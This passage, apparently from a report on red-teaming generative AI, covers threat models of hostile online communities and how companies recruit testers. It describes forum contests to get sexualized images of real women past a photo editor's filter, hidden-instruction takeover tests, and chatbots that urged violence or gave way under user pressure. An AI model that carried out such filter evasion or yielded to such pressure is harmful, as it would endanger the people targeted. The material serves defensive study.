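| Rewards | Praise for difficult pictures | Attention for a discovery or a reaction from the target |
| Triggers | A new tool or a celebrity in the news | The target posts something or complains |
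| Usual targets | Famous women, sometimes classmates or relatives | People the forum already has a file on |
| Resources | Time, shared guides, photos from acquaintances | Years of saved posts and pictures |
| Reaction to being blocked | Members ask each other for another method | Members publish the complaint and try another product |

A team could fill in much of such a table from patterns researchers have measured on 4chan, Kiwi Farms and Twitch. The team should mark entries that come from a single site or interview, because those are the first to question if a test gives a surprising result.

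Next, the team writes three scenarios:

- **Copying:** a user posts a sexualized picture of a stranger in the gallery. Other users apply the same instructions to photos of people they know. They don't belong to any forum.
- **Contest:** members of the image-trading forum compete to get a sexual picture of an actress past the filter. One succeeds and writes a guide. The company blocks that method, and the members start looking for another.
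- **Campaign:** members of the harassment forum make humiliating pictures of a woman they have followed for a year and send them to her employer. She complains to the company. They post her complaint and make more pictures.

The team ranks these scenarios by multiplying each one's chance of happening in the first month by the number of people it would hurt and by its severity on a scale from 1 to 10.

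| Scenario | Chance | People hurt | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 80% | 500 | 2 | 800 |
| Contest | 60% | 200 | 3 | 360 |
| Campaign | 30% | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The campaign comes last by a wide margin, and would still come last if the team raised its severity to 100, but it is the scenario most likely to put somebody in physical danger. A sensible team would decide before scoring to test any scenario likely to endanger people physically, whatever its total. The scores are useful for starting a discussion about priorities, but the chances are guesses, so the team shouldn't take the totals too seriously.

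Finally, the team writes down what evidence would count against each scenario. It can check the copying scenario during a small trial by counting how often people reuse harmless instructions, such as those for turning a portrait into a cartoon. If hardly anyone does, the gallery is less dangerous than the team thought. The contest scenario depends on sharing being helpful, so it would be less plausible if testers who compared notes did no better than testers who worked alone. The campaign scenario would fail if the editor couldn't produce a recognizable face from the kind of old snapshot the forum has.

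The team can also check its predictions about the communities after release. If nobody on the image-trading forum has mentioned the editor after a month, the team was probably wrong about the forum's interest. The team should say beforehand where it will look, since members may be talking in private. A scenario such as "bad actors may misuse the editor" can't be proved wrong, so it isn't worth including.

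### How many attempts a test needs

Suppose testers make 2,000 attempts to get a sexual picture of a real woman past the editor's filter. An attempt is relevant if it uses the approach the forum's members would use. About one relevant attempt in 500 uses wording that works half the time, and all other attempts fail. The chance that a relevant attempt succeeds, p, is therefore 0.001.

The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. So the chance of at least one success is:

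1 − (1 − p)^n

If all 2,000 attempts are relevant, the testers have an 86% chance of finding the weakness. If only 5% are relevant, that leaves 100 relevant attempts and a 9.5% chance. In both cases the report may show 2,000 attempts and no successes, so a reader who sees only the total can't tell a fairly good test from a poor one.

With a count of zero after 2,000 relevant failures, the team can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.15%, but with a count of zero after 100, it can only be 95% confident that p is below about 3%.

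A good threat model helps testers make more of their attempts relevant. If it raised the relevant share from 5% to 50%, the testers' chance of success would rise from 9.5% to 63% with the same number of attempts. But if the model is wrong about the forum's approach, redirecting attempts makes the test worse.

The formula relies on two assumptions that aren't quite true: that p is the same for every attempt, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that knowing one result doesn't help you predict the next.

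When p varies, the team has to multiply together each attempt's chance of failing. Out of 2,000 relevant attempts, four on average would use the wording that works half the time. If exactly four did, the chance of at least one success would be 94%. The 86% figure is lower because it allows for fewer than four doing so.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that much of a model's risk often comes from a few prompts. They measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful reply, then used the ten most dangerous to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set was to do so. Their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But they assumed that the test prompts resembled those people would use after release, and that attackers did not adapt. The method can therefore help a team that has run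 too few tests, but only if those tests use the right approach.

A lack of independence between attempts can do more damage. Suppose the testers have only 20 ideas and try each one 100 times with a few words changed, much as Anthropic's crowdworkers reused templates. If all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the team has in effect made 20 attempts rather than 2,000, and its chance of finding the weakness drops from 86% to 2%.

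### What happens when members share a method

Now suppose the company releases the editor with this weakness and takes 12 hours to fix it. At 2,000 attempts an hour, the forum's members would make 24,000 attempts in that time.

If the members keep their methods to themselves, about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and they produce about 24 harmful pictures, compared with about 12,000 if they all use the wording that works half the time. Testers working separately would have measured an attack success rate of 0.1% in both cases.

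The larger figure assumes that everyone has the method from the start, that the number of attempts stays constant, and that the fix works completely. Changing these assumptions changes the total a good deal:

| Change to the assumptions | Harmful pictures |
|---|---|
| Nobody shares | 24 |
| One attempt in ten uses the shared method | About 1,200 |
| The method takes six hours to reach everyone, then everyone uses it | About 6,000 |
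| Everyone uses it from the start | About 12,000 |
| Everyone uses it from the start, but the fix takes one hour | About 1,000 |

Even limited sharing produces about 50 times as many pictures as no sharing. Success might also attract newcomers, which would raise the numbers, though limits on free accounts would lower them. The twelve-hour estimate may be too short, since methods that circulated on cybercrime forums often worked for days.

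The example also suggests that a company should spend more on stopping a shared method quickly than on making it harder to find. At 2,000 attempts an hour, somebody would find the working method after about half an hour on average. Making it twice as hard to find would delay this by another half hour and prevent about 500 of the 12,000 pictures. Fixing the problem in six hours would prevent about 6,000. A red team therefore has to find out how quickly staff would notice a shared method and stop it, as well as how often the filter fails.

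### Objections to planning around communities

Critics could object that the team will prepare for past raids rather than future ones. Much of the research on raids is already old, and a group's slang and favorite targets can change within weeks, so a filter built around last year's slogans would be nearly useless.

The best protection is to base scenarios on lasting habits, such as asking other members for help after a block, and to leave out slogans. A team can also test its approach by building a threat model only from research published before a known incident, then checking how much of the incident the model would have predicted. For the Grok incident, this model would probably have predicted the requests but not their scale.

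Attacks that nobody has tried yet also deserve some effort. Article 10 of the EU's rules for banks, which Springlex (2025) reproduces, allows at most one scenario that isn't based on intelligence about real attackers, and that scenario may be fictional. A company with an entirely new kind of product has less history to learn from and may want several.

Stereotyping is a more serious worry. A company that studies a hostile community could start to suspect everyone who shares its jokes, politics or age. It could also misjudge who the victims are. In a survey of 50,000 people in 22 countries, Thomas and colleagues found that men were slightly more likely than women to report online abuse (49% to 46%). Women were more than twice as likely to report sexual harassment, while men reported more physical threats. A team that assumed every victim was a woman would therefore misjudge who faces some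 kinds of abuse, such as physical threats.

To limit stereotyping, profiles should record what people do and leave out who they are. Describing someone as "a lonely young man" instead of "a member who writes guides for beginners" mostly gives testers a prejudice rather than something to act out. The company should also keep these profiles out of its decisions about individual users, because reading the same forum as a harasser is not evidence of misusing a photo editor. Some prejudice will remain because testers will still imagine somebody, so it helps to have people from the groups under attack read the scenarios before anyone uses them.

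A threat model that covered only forums would miss a good deal of abuse, because people who belong to no hostile community also carry out attacks. Thomas and colleagues include partners, relatives and classmates among the attackers, and 6% of the people in their survey said that someone they knew had broken into one of their accounts. The Grok requests also seem to have come largely from ordinary users. A threat model limited to forums would also miss harms that involve no attacker.

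This objection is right, and limiting how much of the testing depends on communities would address it. The photo editor's team might base a third of its attempts on people acting alone. Some of the work will overlap, since a method that starts on a forum can spread to people who have never visited it. But a former partner who knows a woman's password can do things that no forum member can, so the team needs a separate scenario for him.

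The hardest objection to answer is that a sensible product manager would have thought of all this anyway, because nobody needs four weeks of research to guess that people will use a photo editor to make fake nudes. The objection is probably right about the copying scenario.

Product sense is not very reliable, however. In Mead's comparison, none of the three methods led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. Many participants were beginners, and a company's own staff would know their product better, but that experience may not teach them how people on a harassment forum treat a complaint. After reading about the threats to their system, one developer in the study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues said of data leaks, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". That threat was technical, though, and the developer learned of it from a threat modeling method, not from fieldwork.

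A company can find out at little cost whether field research helps it test its own products. Before anyone reads the research, the product team writes a list of scenarios and sets it aside. A second group uses the research to write its own list. Testers then try both lists without knowing which is which, and the company counts the harms that only one list uncovered. If the lists are much the same, the company can skip the research next time.

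## Whom AI companies recruit as red teamers

Red teamers play the attacker described in a threat model. AI companies recruit them through at least seven channels, each of which favors some candidates over others.

| Channel | What gets someone in | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff team | Skill in security, engineering or policy | People who know a hostile community well but don't want a job in technology |
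| Expert network | Recognized knowledge of a field | People who learned about abuse by living through it |
| Partner organization | An institution with a record in one subject | Independent researchers |
| Contractor | Time to do paid tasks on a platform | Anyone who needs weeks to think about one problem |
| Bug bounty | Ability to break a particular safeguard | People who can recognize a harm but can't produce it |
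| Public contest | Free time and a liking for puzzles | People who can't risk attracting attention |
| Government tester | Expertise in national security | Experts on abuse that threatens one person, not a country |

The last column is an inference from the entry requirements, not a count of who applied.

### Staff, contractors and governments

Microsoft's *3 takeaways* (2025) dates the company's AI red team to 2018. Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* describes red teams as groups of cybersecurity experts. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's Safeguards team has a wider mix, with engineers and specialists in policy, enforcement, data science and threat intelligence. Its staff also watch social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums for signs of misuse. This is close to field research, though Anthropic doesn't say whether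 the people who watch the forums also help plan the tests.

A company's staff matter more than their numbers suggest because they influence which outsiders it recruits. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that internal teams usually make the first decisions about what to test because they have seen the early results. The company then chooses outsiders who know those areas. OpenAI gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power when testing GPT-4, and put more weight on misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. Outside testers can later add other areas, but staff who have never thought about harassment forums are unlikely to invite someone who has studied one.

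Contractors do the more routine work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that the company hires crowd workers through data work platforms to compare replies, evaluate safety and attack its models. Its contracts with the platforms include standards for the workers' wellbeing.

Bug bounties, which pay people for the weaknesses they report, attract a different group of red teamers. Anthropic runs several through the platform HackerOne, including some for the classifiers that guard its models. In its experience, bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle weaknesses.

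Public contests attract general testers too, but what they look for depends on the contest's rules. In HackAPrompt, a worldwide competition, the goal was almost always to make a model produce one fixed phrase, so an entrant could certainly have won without thinking about who might get hurt. In *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) wondered whether that goal had influenced the methods people used.

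AI companies give government testers the most help. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic gave them versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, documents explaining how the safeguards worked, and live scores from the classifiers. They were in touch daily at critical times. One weakness the testers found led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching them. Microsoft also works with the US center, and its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes plans to develop shared methods for testing misuse and unexpected behavior.

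A domain expert with an ordinary account and a few hours to test has none of these advantages, so a company that compared the two would partly be measuring the difference in access it had given them.

System cards, the safety documents that companies publish about their models, show what outside testers examine. For Fable 5, the nonprofit METR tested whether the model could do AI research. The UK institute tested its hacking skills, safeguards and general behavior, and the company Andon Labs also tested its behavior. The headings on child safety, self-harm, eating disorders and elections list no outside testers. This is weak evidence, since experts may have helped write those tests, but it suggests that outside scrutiny is heaviest where the feared harm is catastrophic.

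AI models now do some of the attacking as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company used automated attackers alongside internal and external human testers. OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan, a company that builds automated red-teaming tools, to test whether instructions hidden in other material could take over the model. Ahmad and colleagues expected automation to free human testers for the most valuable areas. If it does, companies will have reason to recruit people more for their knowledge and less for their persistence.

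### Recruiting for knowledge of a harm

In 2023, OpenAI invited domain experts to join a Red Teaming Network that it could call on throughout a model's development. It wanted people with:

- demonstrated expertise or experience in a relevant field
- a passion for improving AI safety
- no conflicts of interest
- diverse backgrounds, including people from underrepresented groups
- different parts of the world represented
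- fluency in more than one language

Applicants didn't need technical ability or experience with AI. The company listed 26 fields as examples, including anthropology, sociology and child safety. Harassment and extremism were not on the list, although an expert on either could have applied under another heading. Applications closed that December.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards, from subject-matter expert probing, in which experts try the model on realistic tasks and fill in surveys about what it can do. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology experts used a version of the model that answers any request. They worked through dangerous scenarios of their own and scored how much the answers would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

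An ethnographer might be more useful as a prober than as a red teamer. Someone who has spent years on a harassment forum may be bad at getting past a filter but could judge whether an unfiltered answer would help a member find a target's workplace or only repeat what the forum's guides already explain. Probing can show that an answer would be dangerous, but not that anyone could get it from the released product.

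In Anthropic's policy vulnerability testing, outside experts in fields such as terrorism, radicalization, child safety and mental health first identify areas of concern. They and Anthropic then try difficult prompts and compare the model's replies with the company's policies. Anthropic uses the results in its policies, training and detection. Because the experts start with their own concerns, they can point out harms that the policies don't cover.

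Anthropic's published example is fairly mild. During the 2024 US election, it worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, to test when Claude might give outdated information about voting. Anthropic added a banner pointing users to reliable sources. This shows that an outside partner can change a product, but not what experts on radicalization found or whether they drew on knowledge of particular communities.

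In July 2026 Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that no internal team can supply all the languages, regional knowledge and specialist skills that testing now needs. The company has made unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists to take part in red teaming directly.

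The gifts are small. A research group at New York University that studies the longer-term effects of highly capable AI received $25,000, according to NYU (2026). If all 18 labs received the same amount, Microsoft spent $450,000 in total. The gifts don't require anyone to test a Microsoft product, so a lab's membership isn't evidence that it has done red teaming.

One recipient's work is close to the subject of hostile communities. Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, reports another $25,000 gift, to Emily Tseng's lab at the University of Washington. Tseng studies digital safety, technology's role in people's relationships, and how designers can anticipate misuse. She had just finished a fellowship at Microsoft Research, where she worked on AI safety. But neither the university nor Microsoft describes her as an ethnographer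 of hostile communities.

None of these recruitment documents mentions hiring such an ethnographer, or a former member or past target of a hostile community. Companies may still have hired such people, since the documents mostly name organizations rather than individuals. Job advertisements, staff lists or contracts might include evidence of this.

### People who attack models for fun

Many people attack AI models without any company recruiting them. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's launch. They began with the most active people in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The participants included senior scientists, students, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. A few worked on professional red teams, but most attacked models in their own time.

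Their main motives were curiosity and fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody exposed the models' weaknesses in public. Others enjoyed the attention, and one wanted to be hired to do it.

The community was small and friendly. One participant estimated that its active core on Twitter was about a dozen people, who riffed on one another's ideas. Members also shared results on Reddit, Discord and Slack, and took care to credit other people's work. Even professionals collected methods from Twitter. Only one participant recalled being criticized for posting, by someone who thought publicity had made the attacks more popular.

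This looks similar to the 4chan image contests, where people also shared methods, earned praise for difficult results and treated new restrictions as a challenge. If the definition of a hostile community includes any group that rewards its members for defeating a product's rules, it would, strictly applied, cover the hobbyists too.

The important difference between the hobbyists and the 4chan users is what they did with a success. The hobbyists usually showed off the model's failure, and many hoped developers would learn from it. The 4chan users counted it a success when they got a sexual picture of a real woman. One hobbyist made a similar distinction, saying that a rude reply on your own screen is no big deal, but tricking a public bot into insulting other people is trolling them.

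This contrast calls for caution. The participants described their own intentions, and Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people would be unlikely to admit to anything illegal. The researchers also defined red teaming as non-malicious, so the study could hardly have found malicious red teamers. Of the twelve people they approached who were not men, only four agreed to talk. A method that a hobbyist publishes as a joke also works equally well for someone who wants to hurt a classmate.

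Hobbyists are an obvious choice for getting past filters but a less obvious source of ideas about harassment. Several of the study's participants doubted that offensive output, which gets so much press attention, was among the most serious harms, and one said, "I don't think we care if an AI says racist things." Bullying on social media appears only once in the study's list of harms that participants mentioned, though the interviewers hadn't asked about harms directly. Most participants also kept no organized record of what they tried. A hobbyist could imitate the skilled member of an image-trading forum very well, but would need someone else to explain what the other members would do with the picture.

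### Ethnographers

An ethnographer of a hostile community knows what its members admire, what bores them and how they react when a service blocks them. Knowing how members earn status should stay useful longer than knowing their slang. Before hiring anyone, a company should ask when that person last spent time in the community, and whether that was before members began using AI.

People who agreed to talk to a university researcher did not necessarily agree to help an AI company design its safeguards. If they find out that the researcher is working for one, they may lose trust and stop talking, and the company would lose the source of knowledge it was paying for. An ethnographer can reduce this risk by sharing general patterns with the company but not field notes or names.

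The work may also expose ethnographers to the kind of harassment Doerfler and colleagues documented, so testers should be able to keep their names out of system cards.

Ethnographers are worth including on a red team, paired with people who can test AI systems. The usual objection to hiring them is that they can't test, but most of what they know is useful before testing, when the team is choosing scenarios, and afterwards, when someone has to judge whether a reply would matter to the hostile community.

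### Former members

Former members may know what happened in private channels that researchers never entered. They can explain which jokes were meant as instructions, who did the work and why people gave up. Their knowledge probably goes out of date fastest, because it ends when they leave. It may also be narrow, since someone who spent two years reacting to other people's pictures can say little about how members made them.

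Computer security firms have long hired former hackers, whose skills they can check by asking for a demonstration. This is only a partial precedent for hiring former harassers, who mainly offer accounts of a group and have reasons to exaggerate its abilities or play down their own part. A company can check those accounts against old posts and court records, as Coleman did with her informants.

It is also hard to be sure that someone has left a hostile community. Coleman didn't realize that Sabu was working for the FBI, and a company could just as easily fail to notice that a recruit was still loyal to the community. Giving someone whose loyalty is uncertain an unprotected model, or a list of weaknesses the company hasn't fixed, would be reckless. Interviewing them carries much less risk and would probably produce most of the benefit.

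Deciding what to pay former members of hostile communities is difficult. Paying nothing treats their time as worthless, but a generous fee could look like a reward for abuse, especially to the people they abused. An hourly rate for interviews, with no bonus for alarming information, seems the fairest compromise. Former members also need protection, since their old group may regard them as traitors.

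### Past targets

Targets of online attacks know things that attackers and researchers cannot easily see. They see every message in a dogpile, and they know which threats forced them to change their lives, which reports a platform ignored, and what the attackers did after being blocked.

Targets' knowledge of attacks stays fairly useful over time. A service may have changed its reporting form, but a picture sent to someone's employer does the same sort of damage as before. But targets see only the receiving end, so they often have to guess who the attackers were and how they organized, and one person's experience may be unusual.

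The greatest risk of recruiting people who have been abused is that testing makes them relive the abuse. Ahmad and colleagues warn that thinking like an attacker and handling harmful material can cause psychological harm, which is especially worrying for people from marginalized groups. They recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. They don't report how often testers suffer such harm or how well these measures work, so a company shouldn't assume that offering counseling makes the work safe.

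It is better to prevent most of the exposure, since past targets don't have to write abusive prompts or look at the results. For the invented photo editor, they could read the scenarios, say what the team has missed and try to report a picture without an account. They should be able to skip any scenario, or stop, and still receive the full fee. Otherwise someone who lost work because of harassment may feel unable to refuse.

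A company could also go through a support organization, which can gather several people's views and keep their names private. Anthropic does something similar when it works with ThroughLine, an online crisis support organization, on how Claude should respond to people who talk about self-harm. But the company then hears a summary, which may leave out a detail that would have changed a test.

If a company could recruit from only one of the three groups, an ethnographer with recent fieldwork would usually be the best choice, having seen many members and many targets. For a product that can show strangers a real person's face or address, past targets should come first. These judgments are based on what each group is in a position to know, not on evidence that they find more harms than general testers.

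### How the terms filter people

Even a company that wants these people may offer terms they can't accept. Members of OpenAI's network work under non-disclosure agreements, and the company warned applicants that projects could remain confidential indefinitely. In November 2025 it published extracts from its contracts with outside assessors, under which anything they discover using an unreleased model is confidential. After the model's release, they may use the work in research if OpenAI first approves it in writing.

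OpenAI has good reasons for some of this confidentiality, since a working attack that leaks before the company fixes the weakness could help the people the test was meant to stop. Several organizations, including METR, have also published their findings after a review. But an established organization can negotiate, and its staff get paid whether or not a report comes out. A young ethnographer who needs publications may be unable to risk being kept from publishing. For a past target of a hostile community, the agreement could mean keeping quiet about a weakness in a product that people might use against her.

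Microsoft's gifts avoid this problem because they leave the labs free to pursue their own research, but the gifts alone don't provide early access to a model. A researcher may have to choose between the freedom to publish and the chance to find a problem before release.

Conflict-of-interest rules are sensible in principle because, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, testers often have research or business interests of their own, and early access can give them an unfair advantage. But people who know a harm well usually have some stake in it. An ethnographer may have a grant from a rival company, and a past target may be campaigning against the developer or suing it. OpenAI's call didn't explain what counted as a conflict, and a strict reading would leave only people with no stake in the subject. Companies would lose fewer knowledgeable testers if they asked testers to disclose their interests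 and kept them away from decisions that affect those interests.

How companies pay red teamers, as well as how much, affects who takes part. OpenAI pays its network for time spent on projects and says that no payment to outside assessors depends on the results, so a tester who finds nothing still gets paid. A bounty pays only for success, which suits a hobbyist with a good salary but not a former streamer who can't afford to spend a month looking for a weakness that may not exist.

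Time may be the strictest limit on who can contribute field research. OpenAI told applicants that as little as five hours a year would be valuable, so busy people can join. But the four weeks of research behind a European bank test come to roughly 160 hours, so someone giving ten hours can correct a scenario but can't do the fieldwork behind it.

None of these companies states how much notice it usually gives. If testers get a week, most places will go to people who are already under contract and know how to use the testing software. University researchers may need permission for outside work, and ethics approval if they plan to study the results. Past targets may want time to talk to a counselor or a lawyer before agreeing to anything. A company can avoid much of this delay by signing agreements and arranging support months before it has a model to test, and by paying people for that preparation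 even if it never launches the model.

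## Whether domain experts find harms that general testers miss

Companies recruit domain experts expecting them to find harms that crowdworkers and contest entrants would miss. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have published a fair test of it for harassment or other social harms. The closest studies measure several different things.

### Four ways an expert could do better

A domain expert could get more harmful results out of a system, find different harms, find more serious ones, or be better at recognizing harm. The invented photo editor shows how these differ:

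| Outcome | What to count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More successes | The share of attempts that produce a harmful result | An expert gets past the nudity filter eight times in 100, a general tester four times |
| Different harms | Distinct problems that the other group didn't report | An expert finds that the complaint form shows a woman's name to the person who made the picture |
| More serious harms | How much damage each problem would do | An expert makes a picture that reveals where someone lives, a general tester a rude picture of an actor |
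| Better judgment | How often a tester can tell harmful results from harmless ones | An expert recognizes a picture of an empty chair as a taunt about a target's dead brother |

A tester can do well on one of these and badly on another. A company that looked only at attack success rates would keep someone who got past the nudity filter in fifty similar ways, even though that person had probably found only one problem. It would drop someone who never got past the filter but who may have been the only person to notice the complaint form.

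The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the makeup of a red team can significantly influence what it finds, including which risks it covers. Domain experts may therefore find different harms than general testers do, but not necessarily more useful ones. *Reality Check* (2025) argues for testers from the general public, who may use a system in ways that experts don't anticipate, such as in other languages or cultures. An expert who has spent ten years studying one forum may also keep looking for that forum's habits in a product whose users have never heard of it.

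### Crowdworkers, matched judges and regional contests

Anthropic's 2022 study of crowdworkers is the usual starting point. Participants received instructions to "make the AI behave badly" but no worked examples, according to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026). Alvarado Garcia and colleagues count about 38,000 entries in the resulting dataset.

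The study measured successes and recorded the kinds of harm the workers tried to produce. No group of domain experts did the same task, so the data can't be used to identify what the workers missed. The workers also reused templates, which inflated the number of entries. The models they attacked are now far out of date, so the study is mainly useful as a record of what general testers do when they are given a broad goal and paid by the task.

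In 2024, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind published STAR, a method that tells testers which group of people to target and then has members of that group judge the AI's replies. These judges were more sensitive to harm than judges from outside the group. This comparison measured how people judge harm, and it is some of the better evidence that the choice of people affects the result.

More sensitive judges are not necessarily more accurate. Suppose 20 of 100 replies are harmful. Judges from the targeted group flag 30 replies, including 18 of the harmful ones, while other judges flag 15, including 12 of the harmful ones. The first group misses two harmful replies and raises 12 false alarms, while the second misses eight and raises three. Most companies would prefer the first group for a product that could put someone in danger, but they can only make this comparison if they know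 which replies were harmful.

Belonging to a targeted group is different from having studied the attackers. A Black woman may recognize an insult that a white man overlooks, but not know how the members of a harassment forum would use it. STAR is better evidence for including people from targeted groups as judges than for hiring an ethnographer as a tester.

In late 2024, Singapore's media regulator ran a regional contest in which people from nine Asian countries tested language models for cultural stereotypes, in English and in their own languages. Testing in the local languages clearly required specialized knowledge, since someone who can't read Thai is unlikely to notice a stereotype in a Thai reply. But the contest didn't give the same task to comparable testers from outside these countries, so it couldn't measure how much the participants' knowledge helped in English, where outsiders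 might also have noticed stereotypes.

A hostile community's slang is less of a barrier to general testers than a foreign language, because they can look up most of it or ask an AI model to explain it. It is harder for them to look up what the group finds funny, or why a complaint makes things worse, if they don't know to ask.

Hofmann and colleagues, cited by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, found that language models gave speakers of African American English more negative stereotypes, lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of Standard American English. Most testers would not think to look for this harm, and a tester looking for insults could easily miss it because each reply might look acceptable by itself. The harm appears only when somebody compares replies to the two dialects.

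Once researchers have published such a comparison, however, anyone can repeat it. Experts may therefore be necessary for discovering a type of harm but not for testing every later model for it. One practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) similarly wanted experts from different fields to write the first problems for automated red-teaming tools, when a tool has no data or earlier examples to work from. This is one person's opinion, but it would explain why a company might need an ethnographer for a few weeks and general testers, or automated ones, for the rest of the year.

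### What the Crucible figures measure

The biggest gap between two ways of testing comes from Crucible, a website where people try to solve security puzzles by attacking AI systems. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles between February 2024 and March 2025. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

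This measures successes, and it compares tools rather than knowledge of a harm. Even the comparison of tools is hard to interpret because users chose how to work. People who write a program to attack a puzzle are probably better programmers and more determined than the rest. The researchers also first labelled sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated, so someone who typed three prompts out of curiosity and left would have counted as a manual failure.

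The automated category also mixes two kinds of user. Of the 347 cases that involved automation, 160 were purely automated, and 76.9% of those succeeded. In the other 187, the user combined automated and manual sessions, and 63.1% succeeded. Combining the two methods may be less effective, or people may have switched methods because they were stuck on a hard puzzle.

The choice of what to count matters even more. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, but in the same data, users eventually solved 48.8% of the puzzles they tried. Reporting one group's results per attempt and another's per person could make almost any kind of tester look better.

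The figures are even weaker evidence about social harms, because automation helps most when the goal is clear and success is quick to check. Each puzzle had a solution that a computer could verify. A program can easily check whether a model has revealed a protected password, but it can't so easily check whether a picture would humiliate a woman in front of her colleagues. A puzzle's designer has also already decided what counts as a failure, whereas someone testing for harassment has to work out what could go wrong.

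Crucible suggests that anyone comparing experts with general testers should give both groups the same software as well as the same access. But on some puzzles that called for creative thinking, people who succeeded by hand were about five times as fast.

### Mental health and extremism

Clinicians have helped design several recent tests of how chatbots handle a mental health crisis. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) used 106 starting scenarios to generate 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. Some of the simulated teenagers disclosed less, declined help or objected when the chatbot set a limit. The scoring distinguished harmful help from responses that were missing or too late.

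The distinction between harmful replies and missed warnings is probably the most useful thing the clinicians contributed. If a girl mentions hurting herself in her third message and the chatbot cheerfully helps with her homework until her ninth, no single reply contains anything harmful, so a tester looking for harmful output would find none. A clinician would see that the chatbot had ignored a warning for six messages. Four earlier tests that *SAFE-Teen* lists for comparison did not score full conversations, and clinicians had written the scenarios for only one of the four.

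*K-Bench* (2026) covers suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. It tested 125 configurations of 33 AI models on the same 200 written cases, in conversations of up to 20 turns. It drew the cases partly from people's lived experience and used clinicians' judgments to calibrate an automated scorer. Some cases involve no risk, so it can also count false alarms. A test made up only of emergencies would give a high score to a chatbot that refers every user to a crisis line.

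Both of these are benchmarks, so researchers write the cases in advance instead of letting testers adapt their attacks to the product. They mostly measure judgment and a type of harm that other tests may leave out. Neither describes a comparison group without clinical training, though adding one would be fairly simple. Researchers could give such a group the finished conversations and see how many verdicts changed. If few did, a company could have clinicians write the scoring rules and hire others to apply them.

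Specialists in extremism have done work closer to field research. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which also helped Anthropic with its election testing in 2024, drew on more than a decade of studying online radicalization for *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026). According to *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, two analysts ran 180 tests on ten systems, covering antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. The tests produced 1,800 pairs of prompts and replies, ten per test, and the analysts adapted their follow-ups to the chatbots' replies.

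In one conversation about crime by migrants, Gab.ai's chatbot Arya told the user to "Arm your household now" and suggested a patrol of trusted white men. Any tester would recognize that reply as dangerous. In another conversation, a companion chatbot called Nomi gave up its position little by little until, after ten exchanges, it wrote, "I will no longer defend feminism." That reply is harder to classify because people are entitled to criticize feminism, and the analysts were worried by the chatbot's gradual retreat under pressure.

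It isn't clear how much of this required specialists. The analysts knew which grievances to raise and how people who hold them talk. But they also had ten exchanges with each chatbot, and safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. General testers with the same number of exchanges and a list of common grievances might have found much the same failures. With only two analysts, it is also impossible to separate the effect of their expertise from that of their individual writing styles.

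Tech Against Terrorism (2026) launched a benchmark at the United Nations in July 2026 and reported that many models gave meaningful help with bombs or mass-casualty attacks in reply to simple, single questions. If that is right, getting the answers took no special skill. Specialists were more useful for judging whether the answers would help an attacker, as biologists did for OpenAI. Tech Against Terrorism also offers to help developers build safeguards, so it has some interest in finding that they need help.

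### Elevate

In the November 2026 interview *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) spoke to Mackenzie Rice about Elevate, a new benchmark that the Christchurch Call Foundation had used to test 11 chatbots. The Foundation supports an agreement between governments and technology companies that followed the murder of 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. The killer streamed the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes.

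Rice said that most earlier tests in this area dealt with practical help for attackers, such as planning, propaganda and weapons. Her team wanted to know what a chatbot does earlier, while someone's motivation to hurt people is still developing. Choosing this question drew on specialist knowledge. A general tester told to "look for terrorism risks" would probably ask for a bomb recipe, get a refusal and report that the safeguard worked.

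Elevate has two kinds of scenario. In exploration scenarios, a simulated user looks for information, and the chatbot should recognize when to refuse or leave something out. In expression scenarios, the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid making the user's ideology more extreme. Refusing to talk is often safe when somebody wants information about an attack, but it may be a poor response to a man who is angry about losing his job and has started to blame immigrants.

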